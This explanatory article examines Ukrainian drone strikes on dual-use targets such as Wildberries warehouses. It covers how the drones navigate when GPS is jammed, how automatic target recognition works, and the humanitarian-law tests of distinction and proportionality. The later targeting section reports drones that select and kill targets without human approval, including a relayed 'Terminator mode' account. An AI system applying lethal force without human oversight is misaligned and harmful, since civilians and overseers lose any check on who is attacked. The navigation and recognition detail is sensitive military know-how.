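# Long-range drone strikes on dual-use commercial logistics: autonomy, evidence and the law

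## What is a long-range drone strike on a dual-use target?

A long-range drone strike is an attack by an uncrewed aircraft on a target far behind the front line, often hundreds of kilometres away. Most such attacks use a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and is destroyed on impact. A dual-use target is a place or thing that serves both civilians and armed forces. Railway bridges, power stations and online shops' warehouses can all be dual-use targets. A dispute over such a warehouse brought the subject to wide attention in 2026.

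In the early hours of 16 August 2026, Ukrainian drones set fire to such a warehouse about 45 kilometres south of Moscow. It belonged to Wildberries, Russia's biggest online retailer. Ukraine's Defence Ministry called it the company's largest, at 250,000 square metres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine launches one of its largest drone attacks on Moscow Oblast* (2026). The strike was part of a much larger raid. The regional governor claimed that air defences had shot down 187 drones around Moscow and that one person had died there. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have downed 822 drones across the country. The newspaper could not verify any of these claims.

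A few hours later, in a sunflower field in southern Ukraine, soldiers of the 413th "Raid" Unmanned Systems Regiment launched about 20 small, plane-like drones towards Russia. An Associated Press team watched, and its reporter Efrem Lukatsky described the scene in ABC News' *A warehouse burns near Moscow* (2026). The regiment's commander, Yevhen Karas, told the journalists that his unit had taken part in the warehouse strike during the night. The morning launch was a separate attack, on targets that the report does not name. The soldiers followed a routine of preparing each drone, checking its systems, moving it into position, launching it and waiting for the result before starting again. Karas hoped that the campaign would make ordinary Russians feel the effects of the war and so push Moscow back to negotiations.

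### Deep strikes and middle strikes

Ukrainian forces classify these attacks by distance. A deep strike hits a target hundreds to about two thousand kilometres behind the front, usually a fixed one such as a refinery, an airbase or a warehouse. The maximum range keeps increasing. By early August 2026, drones had hit a Wildberries warehouse in Yekaterinburg, more than 2,000 kilometres from the border, and a refinery in western Siberia nearly 2,500 kilometres away, according to Associated Press' *A Russian retail giant’s warehouse burns after Ukraine's latest long-range drone attack* (2026).

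Middle strikes have a shorter range than deep strikes, roughly 30 to 200 kilometres according to *Middle-strike operations* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That range falls between deep strikes and the small drones that pilots steer by video near the front. Ammunition depots, command posts, supply routes and air-defence radars lie at that depth. Middle strikes increased quickly in 2026. Ukrainian forces carried out nearly 350 strikes at depths of 30 to 120 kilometres in March alone, according to ArmyInform's *Inside Ukraine’s Middle Strike Strategy* (2026), an interview with a planner who uses the callsign Falco. "2026 has become the year of targeting logistics," Falco told the agency, which belongs to Ukraine's defence establishment.

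The boundaries between strike ranges are conventions that people draw differently. *From Front Lines To Refineries*, OdishaBytes' version of a Reuters report, cites sources who put middle strikes at 30 to 180 kilometres. *A Primer on the Difference Between Long and Medium/Mid Range Strike* says that no definition is universally accepted, and proposes considering purpose as well as distance. On this view, long-range strikes resemble the strategic bombing of the Second World War because they aim to damage the industries that sustain the enemy's war effort. A retailer's depot fits that description less easily than a refinery or a drone factory.

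The two kinds of strike also depend on each other. Middle strikes that destroy radars and launchers open gaps for long-range drones to fly through on their way to Moscow or the Urals. The ministry gives this as its reason for investing in both, and the commanders and analysts who spoke to Reuters gave the same explanation.

The aircraft overlap too. The drones in the sunflower field were FP-1s, propeller-driven drones made by the Ukrainian company Fire Point. Rozouvan (2026), in *Eurosatory 2026*, gives the maker's specifications for the FP-1 as a range of up to 2,700 kilometres, a payload of up to 60 kilograms and a flight time of up to 18 hours, which implies a speed of about 150 kilometres an hour. The FP-2 is a reworking of the same design with a shorter range of up to 700 kilometres and a heavier warhead of up to 200 kilograms. Published figures for both models vary considerably. DroneXL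 (2026), a trade site, describes an FP-1 that carries 105 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres, after engineers moved the fuel tank into the wings to free space in the fuselage. The figures vary partly because there are new versions and partly because a drone that carries more fuel can carry less explosive, so a range figure means little without the warhead weight.

### Why commercial buildings came within reach

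Hitting a building a thousand kilometres inside a defended country used to take a bomber or a cruise missile, and Ukraine has few of either. "Our defense forces lack cruise and ballistic missiles," the commander of another launch unit told NPR in June 2026 (*Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia*, Michigan Public). His soldiers launched without a runway, from pads they hammered into a farm field, using a motorcycle engine and a cable to get each drone up to take-off speed. They launched at least ten drones in about two hours and drove away before the Russians could find them.

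The drones are also cheap. DroneXL put the price of an FP-1 at roughly $55,000 in March 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $50,000 drone just did what only $500,000 munitions could* describes a raid of more than 2,000 kilometres on a refinery in Tyumen. Russia's standard one-way attack drone, the Shahed, also cost as little as $50,000, compared with millions for a single Kh-101 cruise missile, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* (2025). At DroneXL's price, all the aircraft in the sunflower-field launch together cost about $1.1 million.

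That comparison makes the drone look somewhat better than it is. The drone is slow, and Russia intercepts most of the ones Ukraine sends, as NPR also reported. If air defences stopped nine out of ten, to use an illustrative figure, each warhead that arrived would cost $550,000 in drones. An FP-1's warhead is also small. Fire Point's own cruise missile, the Flamingo, carries nearly 1,150 kilograms, about ten to twenty times as much.

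Low prices let militaries buy more drones, which makes more targets worth attacking. Falco explained that drones with the range for middle strikes used to be expensive, so a few specialised units held them and saved them for air-defence systems and other high-value targets. Once manufacturers could produce cheap ones in quantity, planners could work through the enemy's infrastructure systematically. The same logic plausibly holds for deep strikes. A commander with thousands of drones can send some of them to a depot full of consumer goods, rather than reserving them all for arms plants and airbases as they would a handful of missiles.

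Warehouses are vulnerable to long-range drones. *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Wildberries kept its stock in about two dozen huge, unprotected depots, some as large as 300,000 square metres. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia, told the agency that such sites are "not really built to be able to shrug off drone strikes". *Why Kyiv keeps attacking Russian retail giant Wildberries* (Loginov, 2026) notes that they are also highly flammable. Sixty kilograms of explosive would do little damage to a concrete bunker, but it can do serious damage to a hall packed with clothing and household goods by starting a fire.

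### Three tasks that share the word "autonomy"

People often describe these drones as autonomous or guided by AI. Either phrase can refer to any of three jobs, and failing to distinguish between them causes a good deal of confusion.

One job is flying the route, which means keeping track of position, holding course and arriving at a point that somebody entered before take-off. At the launch that NPR watched, a soldier used a laptop to check a drone's flight plan. In November 2025 long-range drones steered to their targets by GPS alone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hitting the rear and easing the load on HIMARS* (2025), while mid-range drones kept a live connection to an operator who could guide them by sight. A drone that follows coordinates may fly for many hours without human help, but it has no information about what is at the end of the route. A mistyped digit could send it to a school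 instead of a depot.

Recognising the target is a separate task, in which a person or a computer has to look at the camera image and conclude that a shape is a fuel truck, a radar or the building on the tasking sheet. People can do this over a video link, and by the summer of 2026 they were doing so even with long-range models. *‘This is where democracy beats totalitarianism’* describes operators at computer screens nudging drones towards their targets on a July night. One of the drones weaves between apartment blocks in the Crimean resort of Alushta and crashes into an electricity substation. *I saw firsthand how Ukraine could win the war* (2026) reports that the Raid regiment's pilots also work by laptop, away from the launch site. These reports seem to conflict with the description of long-range drones as guided by GPS alone. The technology probably changed in the months between, though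 practice may also differ between units and missions.

Software can also recognise targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that middle-strike drones such as the FP-2, the Hornet and the Bulava can operate autonomously in the last kilometres, scanning the terrain and identifying targets. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the same class of weapon more cautiously, as homing in "semi-autonomously". The difference could be large, because a drone that tracks a truck after an operator has selected it does much less than one that finds the truck itself.

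The remaining job is deciding what may be attacked. For a warehouse, this means knowing what passes through it, who receives the goods, what the enemy's forces would lose if it were destroyed, and how many people work the night shift. A camera in the drone's nose supplies almost none of this, though it can show that a building of the expected shape is where the map puts it. The information has to come from intelligence, and in an attack on a fixed site someone has to weigh it before launch. At Raid, only a tiny number of the drone team know the target until an hour before firing. Most of the crew therefore learn of the decision after it has been made, and their job is to get the aircraft to the target.

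A drone can easily navigate to a target without recognising it or deciding to attack it. A building does not move, so the drone needs only its coordinates, and a drone that flies a thousand kilometres unaided to that point may have recognised nothing and decided nothing. Recognition and decision are harder to separate when the target moves. If a drone searches a stretch of road for military trucks, people have chosen the road and the class of vehicle in advance, but the drone selects the particular truck it will hit by matching an image to that class. An error in recognition is then also an error about who or what gets attacked. With a warehouse, the more serious error is made earlier, by whoever wrongly concluded that the building served the army.

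### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Russia, the invader, and Ukraine, the defender, must follow the same rules on attacks, because IHL applies regardless of who started the war.

Those rules come mainly from treaties and customary law. Treaties bind the states that join them. The most important one on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding. It includes the core of the Protocol, which therefore applies even to states that have not joined the treaty. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that the ban on attacking civilian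 objects and the definition of a military target are customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. Individuals who take part in an unlawful attack on civilian infrastructure may also be committing war crimes.

Treaty and custom do differ on some points, including reprisals. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to force its enemy back within the law. The Protocol forbids Russia and Ukraine to aim reprisals at civilian objects, so neither can justify burning a civilian warehouse by citing the other side's earlier attacks. The United States disputes that custom imposes the same prohibition on all states.

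Three rules apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives, not against civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage it anticipates. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to verify the target, choose means and timing that endanger fewer civilians, warn people where possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Distinction comes first because an attack on anything other than a military objective is unlawful, however carefully the attacker times it or limits casualties.

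Under the principle of distinction, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and the law defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. There is no intermediate class for important infrastructure or for places with both military and civilian uses. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

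"Dual-use" therefore describes how people use something. It is not a legal category, and it does not settle whether anyone may attack a building. Just Security's primer rejects both the common view that a strike on any facility still serving civilians must be unlawful and the view that any link to the armed forces, however thin, opens a facility to attack. A power plant that supplies a military command post, for example, can be a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. Even the primer lapses into shorthand at one point, calling the Wildberries warehouses dual-use "and therefore lawful targets" if Ukraine's account is true, before it sets out the further conditions. Civilians who work in a building remain protected whatever its status, and their likely deaths count in judging whether an attack is proportionate.

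The legal status of each Wildberries warehouse depends on whether the Russian army was drawing supplies from it, which is disputed. President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in July that the warehouses distributed navigation systems, drone components and other supplies for the army. Loginov reports that the Kremlin rejects this and maintains that the company serves only civilian purposes. On Just Security's reading, pressure to give up the fight is not a military advantage, so Karas's hope of pressing Russia towards negotiations would not help Ukraine's legal case. In August the Associated Press reported that drone components, flak jackets and thermal weapon sights were still on sale on the platform. Trade officials would call such goods dual-use, since a hunter or a soldier might buy them, but their sale does not establish that a particular warehouse was supplying the army.

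## How do the drones find their way when satellite signals are jammed?

A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes almost seven hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, and it has to keep track of its position throughout. Satellite navigation makes this easy unless the signals are jammed, in which case the drone can estimate its position from its own motion. That estimate gets less accurate as the flight goes on, so the drone needs some way to correct it, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map.

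### Satellite navigation, jamming and spoofing

The United States runs the GPS satellite navigation system, and Russia, the European Union and China run similar ones. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time of transmission, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. Signals from four satellites are enough to work out latitude, longitude and height and to correct the receiver's clock. The calculated position is usually accurate to within a few metres, and the error does not grow during a long flight.

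Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and reach the ground with less power than thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025). A much closer transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise so that the receiver cannot calculate a position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a wrong one. Software can easily detect jamming, because the position disappears, and switch to another method. An undetected spoof may do more harm, because the drone keeps steering by a false position and could hit something that nobody chose to attack.

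Catherine Mignone writes in the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* that Russian forces have jammed and spoofed GPS across Ukraine continuously since 2022. The interference made American GPS-guided shells and glide bombs perform worse. It also affects Poland and the Baltic countries, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025).

### Why inertial navigation drifts

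Inertial navigation uses no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. Accelerometers measure changes in the drone's speed, and gyroscopes measure its turns. A computer adds up these measurements from the launch point onward to estimate the drone's speed, direction and distance traveled.

Adding up the measurements also adds up their errors. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity. The error in the estimated speed grows every second and carries over into the estimated position. The position error is half the sensor error multiplied by the square of the time. It reaches 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. In the Belfer Center paper, Mignone notes that the error can grow faster still, with the cube of time, depending on which sensor is at fault.

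Other instruments help only partly. A compass gives the heading and an air-pressure sensor gives the speed through the air, but neither measures the wind. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a simulation study of a drone flying without satellite navigation, lists among its limitations that the speed over the ground remains unknown without a separate wind measurement. Over a 1,000-kilometre flight at about 150 kilometres an hour, a steady, uncorrected crosswind of 10 kilometres an hour would push a drone about 67 kilometres sideways.

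Small errors in direction also cause large misses at this distance. A drone that flies one degree off course for 1,000 kilometres ends up about 17 kilometres to one side (1,000 km × sin 1°). The 250,000-square-metre Wildberries warehouse south of Moscow would be about 500 metres across if it were a square, single-storey building. A drone aimed at its centre from 1,000 kilometres away would have to hold its course to within about a seventieth of a degree to hit any part of it.

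### What a regular correction does

A drone doesn't have to be that precise if it can correct its position along the way. Suppose its inertial estimate drifts by 2 kilometres every hour. After 1,000 kilometres, it would be about 13 kilometres off. An accurate position fix every five minutes would keep the error below about 170 metres, plus any error in the fix itself.

Accuracy then depends on the time since the last good fix, especially near the end, and hardly at all on the length of the flight. At the same rate of drift, a drone could fly for seven and a half minutes after its last fix before the error exceeded the 250 metres between the centre of the warehouse and its nearest wall. After half an hour, it would be a kilometre off and would probably hit something else.

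The publication Calibre Defence describes graphs from Flarebright, a British company whose drones compared laser measurements of the terrain with a digital elevation map. The drones' position error climbed gradually, dropped sharply when the comparison succeeded, and then climbed again.

### Matching the ground to a map

Using the ground to correct a weapon's course goes back to the cruise missiles of the Cold War. Terrain Contour Matching, fielded in 1983, measured the height of the ground by radar and looked for the same profile in stored elevation data. In 1986 the Tomahawk missile received a system that compared live images with stored scenes. Mignone traces today's visual navigation to the Tomahawk system and says the basic method is the same but now runs on ordinary cameras and computers. Ukrainian firms install a form of it in their larger attack drones as a backup for when the satellite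 signal or operator link fails, according to Axe (2026), in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*.

In visual navigation, a camera photographs the ground and software picks out features that should look much the same from a satellite, such as road junctions, river bends and the corners of buildings. The software then looks for the same arrangement in stored satellite images with known coordinates. If enough features line up, it can calculate where the camera was. The navigation computer uses that position to correct its inertial estimate, and it can give a clear match more weight than a doubtful one. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says cameras on its middle-strike drones scan roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*.

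The software also needs to know roughly where to look. *SatFix* (2026) explicitly assumes that the drone is somewhere inside a known region and tries to find its position there. On a long flight, the inertial estimate supplies that starting point. The two methods depend on each other, because matching keeps the inertial drift small and the inertial estimate keeps the search area small. If the drift grows too large, the drone may be outside the area that the software is searching, and matching will then fail, leaving the drift uncorrected.

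*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) demonstrates the correction in a real flight. Its system, which won a navigation competition, compares changes in ground height instead of photographs. The researchers deliberately gave the drone a starting position that was 32 metres wrong. After it flew past some trees, the error fell to about 4 metres.

A camera can also measure movement without a map, by tracking how the ground shifts from one image to the next. This gives only the distance and direction travelled since the last image, so errors accumulate much as they do in inertial navigation. *ROVO* (2026) explains that the method also becomes harder at greater heights, because distant ground shifts less between images.

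### How accurate is it in tests?

Published tests of map matching report errors of a few metres to a few tens of metres. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) compared ordinary camera images with satellite images. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) instead matched the layout and shapes of buildings, so that changes in colour or season would matter less. *UASTHN* (Xiao and Loianno, 2025) matched thermal images taken at night with ordinary satellite images.

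| Test | Conditions | Area searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Five flights of 6–12 minutes, 60–150 m above the ground, at 7–14 km/h | Small area around the predicted position | Typical error 2.9 m; 87% of matches succeeded |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | Seven flights of 0.4–3.2 km over built-up areas, about 100 m above the ground | Radius of 6, 9 or 12 km | Errors of 4–41 m; all seven flights located at 6 and 9 km, five of seven at 12 km |
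| Xiao and Loianno | Night flights over desert, farms and roads | Radius of 512 m | Average error about 7 m, after the software rejected about 3% of images as unreliable |

All these errors are small compared with a building 500 metres across. If an attack drone performed as well as the test aircraft, it could navigate accurately enough to hit a large warehouse, though not necessarily a particular part of it.

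An attack drone has a harder job. The FP-1's maker gives its cruising speed as 140 to 180 kilometres an hour, at least ten times as fast as Sharma's drone, and its flights last hours instead of minutes. Matching also became less reliable with height in Sharma's tests. The typical error was about 2 metres at 80 to 100 metres above the ground but 6 metres at 150, where the match failed for more than a fifth of the images. *Beyond Paired Data* (2025) uses a data set that is closer to real conditions, with about 90,000 images from two flights by an ultralight aircraft along the kind of path a drone would take.

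At the illustrative drift of 2 kilometres an hour, a drone would be up to 12 kilometres off after six hours without a fix. That is the largest radius Terlizzi and Fathian searched, and their method could in principle recover the drone's position, provided it was flying over a town. But the method failed on two of the seven flights at that radius, and a drone that had also flown one degree off course for 1,000 kilometres would be outside the search area.

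Average errors can make a method look more accurate than it is. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a position within 25 metres as a success and excludes from its average error any stretch where the error exceeds 50 metres. Terlizzi and Fathian count anything within 100 metres as a success. These measures are reasonable for comparing methods, but the excluded stretches matter most to people living near a target, because that is where a drone might hit the wrong building.

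### Where visual navigation fails

Cloud is the simplest problem, since a camera above it cannot photograph the ground. Radar can measure terrain through cloud, but terrain matching works poorly over flat land. Mignone therefore argues for combining several methods, and simulates a flight under complete cloud cover. Image matching supplied no position fixes, but the simulated drone still obtained one at 93% of its checkpoints, mostly by terrain matching. The simulation uses assumed accuracy figures, and its route crosses an atoll, which has hardly any relief to match. It illustrates how the methods would take over from each other but is weak evidence that they would work on that route.

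Many of the raids happen at night, when ordinary cameras struggle to see. Thermal cameras, which record heat, are usually used instead, as *ScalLoc* (2026) explains. But Xiao and Loianno found that some night-time thermal images have so little contrast that there is nothing to match. In the night flights of *Lights Out* (2026), errors above 5 metres occurred only in particular kinds of scene, but the researchers had used satellite positioning to prepare the reference map. An attacker striking deep inside another country has to rely on whatever images and maps it can obtain from a distance.

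A satellite image taken in summer may be of little use in January because the ground looks so different. *VISTA* (2025) uses images from six flights over the same 3.5 kilometres of forest during one year. The snow, leaves, light and shadows differ so much between flights that the images are hard to match.

Some ground also has too few distinctive features, or too many similar ones, for reliable matching. Xiao and Loianno observe that desert dunes can produce a convincing match in the wrong place. Farmland is less of a problem, though Sharma's matches succeeded 84% of the time over fields, compared with 92% over city rooftops. A route across Russia's farmland and forest would include long stretches of such ground.

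Stored images also go out of date. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) tests this problem at two levels of difficulty. The milder test uses images of 100 places in Switzerland, usually taken about three years apart. The harder test uses satellite images from before and after natural disasters, when whole buildings may have disappeared. War can change a place just as abruptly, for example when a depot burns.

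A bad match is less dangerous if the software can recognise it. Xiao and Loianno's system checks whether several overlapping pieces of an image give the same position, and rejects the image if they do not. The drone then navigates by its inertial estimate, which drifts until the next good match.

### What is known about the FP-1 and the Liutyi

Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told Rozouvan in June 2026 that the FP-1 and FP-2 together fly about 60% of Ukraine's deep-strike missions. The company's claims about the FP-1's range have risen quickly. In TWZ's *Ukraine’s Fire Point CEO On How It’s Making Missiles And Drones*, Terekh put the first version's range at 700 kilometres. In June 2026 the company raised its figure from 1,650 to 2,700 kilometres, according to Khrystoforov's *Ukrainian defence company Fire Point presents upgraded FP-1/2 drones with extended range* (2026).

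In its latest brochure, Fire Point claims a range of 3,400 kilometres with a 60-kilogram payload and a flight time of 20 hours. These figures are at least consistent, since they imply an average speed of 170 kilometres an hour, which is within the range of cruising speeds the company gives. *To Fly Attack Drones 2,100 Miles Inside Russia* (Axe, 2026) reports that the company repeated the range and payload in a July release. The refinery strike in western Siberia, at nearly 2,500 kilometres, was well within the claimed range.

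The price of the longest-range version, which has extra fuel tanks, is less certain. UNITED24 Media's *How a Low-Cost Ukrainian Drone Became Russia’s Worst Long-Range Nightmare* gave the usual figure of $55,000 in December 2025, but that figure predates this version, which Terekh says is more complicated to build.

Fire Point now discloses more about navigation than it once did. In 2025, Trench Art's *Watch Ukraine's Best FP-1 Strike Drone Dodge a Russian Surface-to-Air Missile* called the FP-1's navigation method one of its biggest secrets and could only list satellite navigation, inertial navigation and terrain matching as possibilities. The company's brochure now advertises take-off without GPS, protection against spoofing, and map matching at low altitude by day and night. Terekh told TWZ that the company uses AI to match images with maps and make final corrections, while a person makes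 the final decision. None of these statements gives a figure for navigation error.

Euromaidan Press reports that the second version of the FP-1 had "jam-proof terrain-matching navigation". The description is fair for radio jamming, but cloud or snow could still interfere with a camera. It is also unclear how many FP-1s carry the system. If long-range drones still steered by GPS alone in November 2025, terrain matching may have spread only in 2026. Russian jamming seems to have required constant changes, and DroneXL reports that the company developed seven generations of navigation during the war.

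The Liutyi, made by the state arms company Ukroboronprom, is the other well-known Ukrainian long-range drone, and less is public about it. The maker specifies a payload of 50 to 150 kilograms, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*. In December 2025, UNITED24 Media reported that the Liutyi had a similar range and warhead to the FP-1 but cost three times as much, which would be about $165,000. The difference comes partly from the design. A company representative first presented the Liutyi as also able to fly repeated reconnaissance missions, whereas Fire Point designed the FP-1 to fly once.

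### Russia's Geran drones

Russia's main long-range attack drone, the Geran, is a Russian-built version of the Iranian Shahed, a propeller-driven aircraft that relies on satellite navigation. Terekh says Fire Point set out to match the Shahed's technical characteristics with the FP-1. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* that the Geran resists jamming much better than the Iranian original. They mention antennas with several elements, which make satellite reception harder to jam. Fire Point advertises the same kind of antenna.

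Russia has also built a jet-powered version, the Geran-3, and a decoy called the Gerbera. A spokesperson for Skyfall, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones, told Janes (2026) that jet-powered Gerans reach about 400 kilometres an hour but would run out of fuel if they flew that fast for a whole flight. A faster drone has less time to drift on the way to its target. Each improvement adds to the price, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note that Russia's attack drones have become steadily more expensive.

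Russian engineers are also working on visual navigation. *Глаз дрона* ("The Drone's Eye"), an article in the newspaper Izvestia (Леонова, 2026), describes a system that the engineers say lets drones navigate by video under jamming and without satellites.

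## How much of the targeting is done by machine?

Navigation takes a drone to the right building or stretch of road, but a person or a program still has to choose which object it hits there. Sometimes a person enters a building's coordinates before take-off and the drone flies to that point. Sometimes a person picks an object on a video screen and software steers the drone into it. In a few cases people choose only an area, and software picks a target inside it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, the only machine targeting that either side had used on a large scale by August 2026 was the second kind, in which a person picks the object.

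### From fixed coordinates to free search

A drone sent to coordinates needs no camera to find its target. The basic version of Russia's Geran works this way, as did Ukraine's long-range drones in late 2025.

Lock-on requires a camera. The operator marks an object in the video, and the software stores the object's appearance and steers the drone towards it, even if it moves. Once the software has locked on, the drone can finish the attack without a link to its operator. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, explains that Ukraine developed the technique because jamming kept cutting that link.

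Russia's Lancet, a small attack drone used mostly against military equipment, belongs in this group. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the procedure in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, people at a ground station select one, and the station sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said for the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". The developers of the Tyuvik, a lighter Russian drone, also say that operators choose its targets.

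Lock-on can fail even after a person has chosen the right target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

In a free search, people set the area and the kinds of object to attack, and the software finds the individual target. If no person has to approve the attack, the drone meets the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

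The software does not have to be sophisticated to meet that definition. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) ("Myth of 'smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet drone dispelled"), the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin argues that the American-made Hornet runs only preset algorithms. By his account, it flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and switches on a recognition system that looks for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin has an interest in belittling an enemy weapon, but even if he is right, a Hornet that attacked the first match without human approval would be an autonomous weapon.

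How much people decide in advance also varies. In a Ukrainian test in mid-2024, they apparently chose the area and left almost everything else to the machine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays, as unconfirmed, a report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure, as saying that the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". If that description is right, only the choice of area protected anyone who was not a Russian soldier.

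The same drone can fly under close human control on one mission and search for targets autonomously on another. Its name is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular strike.

### How automatic target recognition works

Automatic target recognition is software that classifies objects in sensor images and marks some of them as targets. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, divides the process into three steps. The software scans the image for anything of interest, estimates what each object is (a vehicle, a person or a structure), and tracks it from one image to the next.

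Classification software usually scores how closely an object resembles the examples in its training data, and marks the object if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developers. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real targets but also marks more objects that only look like them. Reducing missed targets therefore tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, unless the software itself improves.

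Distance also matters, because a truck far away covers only a few pixels. According to CSIS, the typical recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre by 2025, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 24 seconds, so an operator would have at most that long to notice a mistake and stop the attack. But the Institute for the Study of War reported the same year that, according to a Ukrainian manufacturer, the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away and the software had trouble following moving ones, though guidance usually worked on larger fixed-wing drones.

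Ukraine has unusually good data for training such software. A team called Avengers, working with the Ministry of Defence, built a large collection of labelled drone footage and lets approved companies train their models on it. The team tests each model on separate images that show, for example, a particular Russian tank in different colours, hidden in bushes or under a net. These tests can measure how often a model raises false alarms, but the ministry's public explanation of its middle-strike drones doesn't give that rate.

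Developers also prefer small models built for narrow tasks, because such models run on cheap onboard chips and can be retrained quickly. But a narrow model can identify only the classes it was trained on. Software trained to pick out military trucks may have no category for a bus or a bread van, so the developer has to include enough civilian vehicles in the training images for it to learn to ignore them.

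### The campaign on the roads to Crimea

Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply roads in the occupied south are the best-documented use of this software. An officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, described the campaign anonymously in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026). His corps began testing modified drones in early winter and used them in combat from January or February 2026. The modifications let small drones built for a range of 50 kilometres fly as far as 250.

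The officer said the strikes go so deep because supplies travel in larger loads there. Near the front a soldier carries them in a backpack, further back they go by car and then by truck, and beyond that by long-haul trailer and train. Destroying a car near the front might burn 40 litres of fuel, while destroying a tanker far behind the front burns several tonnes. Russia also has much more road to protect at that depth.

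His corps mainly wanted to cut supplies to its own sector in the Donetsk region, and he called the effect on Crimea a by-product. The roads from Rostov through Mariupol carry supplies to both. In June the Defence Ministry expanded the attacks into a national programme, "Logistics Lockdown", with an extra 5 billion hryvnias for drones in its first stage. *Ukraine's Bruising Mid-Range Drone Strikes vs. Russia* (Korshak, 2026) lists the programme's targets as air defences, fuel supplies, roads and logistics hubs in the occupied south and Crimea.

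On 11 June, Ukraine's defence ministry explained the role of AI in the drones. An operator first flies the drone to a designated square on the map, Euromaidan Press reports, and the onboard computer then takes over. The software compares the outlines of objects in the video with the equipment in its training data. When it recognises the designated equipment or structure, it marks it, locks on and adjusts the control surfaces for a dive, according to *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026). The ministry mentions no human approval between the marking and the dive.

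The ministry's example is an air-defence position, where the software looks for a launcher or a radar, which few civilian objects resemble. Trucks on a public highway are much harder to sort, and the ministry does not explain how the software would tell an army truck from a haulier's.

The explanation covers middle strikes, not the deep strikes on warehouses around Moscow or in the Urals. Journalists sometimes apply it to "long-range drones" in general, which makes the warehouse campaign sound more automated than the ministry has claimed.

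Reports from units describe a larger human role. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, describes a night launch by the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment in southern Ukraine. The crew launches Zozulia drones from a catapult, and operators elsewhere in the country fly them by satellite internet. One crew member praised the new drones because they "don't lose signal". The regiment also flies the Bulava, one of the drones the ministry says can identify targets. It pairs each Bulava with a reconnaissance drone that finds targets and relays the radio signal.

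The Azov officer described targeting by both people and software. Commanders divide a road among units, and intelligence officers name the vehicles and cargoes to attack first. The drones then fly in "hunting mode", with both operators and software picking targets. He said that the software can recognise and attack a target without an operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once. But he added that "our policy is that the decision should be made exclusively by the operator". A moment earlier he had said that a person "usually" makes the decision. "Usually" may have been loose wording, or the policy may have exceptions that he did not want to discuss.

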